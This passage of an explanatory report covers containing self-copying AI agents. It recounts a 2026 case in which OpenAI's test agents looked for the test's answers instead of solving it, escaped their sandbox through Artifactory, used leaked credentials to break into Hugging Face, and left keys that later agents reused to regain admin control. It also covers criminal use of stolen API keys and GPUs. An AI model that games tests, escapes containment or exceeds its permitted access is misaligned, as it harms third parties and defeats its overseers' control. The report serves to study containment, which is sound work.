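Google did something similar voluntarily in November 2025, after a US senator complained that Gemma, one of its open-weight models, had invented a criminal accusation against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could easily ask it questions. This served the reasonable aim of making people less likely to come across the model's false claims by accident. Google did not withdraw the model itself, which developers could still use through an API and whose published weights remained available.

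### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented case of a developer stopping its own agents began with a test in which the agents were supposed to find and exploit software weaknesses in an isolated environment. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded in its report on the incident that the agents looked for the answers to the test instead of solving it. They escaped through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and was one of the few services they could reach.

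| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights in Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they decide that it can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised Artifactory offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
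| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert warns OpenAI about activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI stops the test and finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face |
| By 23 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model's whole family and locks down the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
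| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint |

OpenAI does not report in its account of the break-in that the agents copied any model weights, either its own or those on Hugging Face. The agents took four private code repositories, passwords and other credentials, and some private data. The largest file OpenAI mentions was a 731 MB set of test material, less than 1% of the data that Air and colleagues' agents moved when they copied a model. Anyone can download most of the models on Hugging Face, so the agents had no need to steal those.

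This is better evidence of what the agents were after than of what they could have done. On 19 July, agents gained full control of a group of machines in OpenAI's cloud and obtained access tokens for the service that stores the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI's account does not make clear whether those tokens could have given access to the storage that holds its model weights.

The agents did get past one obstacle that had stopped models in earlier tests, the need for identity documents. They found working credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and used them to access other companies' computers. In an unrelated training run in May, an agent had used such a credential to set up a small web service on Hugging Face under someone else's name. During the July attack, agents worked from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left without password protection.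 None of this gave them a machine that could run a large model, but stolen credentials for a GPU account would have worked in the same way.

SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face cut off the intruder on its own systems before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI could then stop the agents at the source, because they all ran on its own hardware. The delay was in noticing the problem, as eleven days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Staff had let the test continue after the first alert in June.

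The clean-up involved much more than stopping a program. On 20 July alone, OpenAI's staff shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI also reinstalled the compromised machines, began rebuilding the whole cluster along with its database and storage, and removed Artifactory from that research environment. Agents had also stored stolen credentials and attack tools in an account at another company, so OpenAI had to preserve that material as evidence and get it taken down.

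Leftover files were dangerous even after the agents that made them had stopped running. On 19 July, agents based on a different research model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. They used these to make themselves administrators again. The second group could continue from where the first had stopped without a copy of its weights. Anyone clearing up after a self-copying agent would therefore have to remove its notes, tools and accounts as well as its replicas.

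OpenAI withdrew the research model but did not delete it. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers had kept them, and began encrypting the checkpoints under new keys. Keeping the model made sense at that stage because investigators might need it as evidence of why it had behaved this way.

OpenAI describes the checkpoint from 29 July as "low-traffic", so it was still receiving some requests six days after the company had reported the model family shut down. OpenAI was looking for its own model on its own machines and had good reason to be thorough, but its first search still missed a running copy. An organisation searching other people's servers for a model that someone was hiding would probably do worse.

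Outsiders can check only part of this account. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the takeover of OpenAI's machines on 19 July, the lockdown of the weights or the discovery of the last checkpoint. The evidence for those events is OpenAI's own account, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

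### Stolen accounts and other people's servers

Criminals already do some of what a self-copying agent would have to do. They steal access to models, and they run programs on servers that other people pay for.

A stolen API key lets a thief use a closed model at the key owner's expense. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to access models such as Claude, and estimated that a victim could face charges of more than $46,000 a day. In October 2026, intruders broke into an old system at OpenCode, which makes an open-source programming assistant. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that the intruders took keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and that several developers received bills for requests they had not made.

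An agent could work in this way without money or identity documents. But the weights stay with the developer, so the agent loses access as soon as the key's owner or the developer cancels the key. An unexpected bill also gives the owner a strong reason to check how the key is being used.

Attackers have also hijacked the hardware. In November 2025, the security company Oligo described a campaign against servers running Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. The attackers broke into servers that their owners had left open to the internet, mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs, and used the servers they controlled to attack others running Ray. To avoid attention, they limited how much of each machine they used. The campaign suggests that a self-copying agent could also find some vulnerable machines with GPUs, which Air and colleagues expect to be the bottleneck. But a large model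 needs enough memory for its weights, whereas a mining program can make money on almost any GPU.

Intruders reached model weights at Fireworks, a company that runs and trains open models for its customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two incidents. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, a criminal group stole billing information and customers' credentials. In the second, attackers broke into another cloud provider, where Fireworks rented machines for research and development. From there they reached Fireworks' machines on 24 October and ran their own program on them.

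According to Clubic, the attackers viewed the weights of some customers' unfinished models. The Russian business publication Инк also reports that Fireworks listed weights among the compromised data. Neither account gives how many models were affected or establishes whether the attackers took complete copies. Nothing suggests that an AI agent was responsible or that the attackers started a replica.

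In the second breach, Fireworks kept data on another provider's machines, and the attackers came in through that provider. A customer that had given its model to Fireworks may never have heard of the other provider, and its own list of copies would probably have ended with Fireworks.

Fireworks told the affected customers and worked on revoking the compromised credentials. Stolen weights can't be revoked the way a stolen key can, so a customer whose model the attackers copied can only train a different one and hope that the old one stops being worth using.
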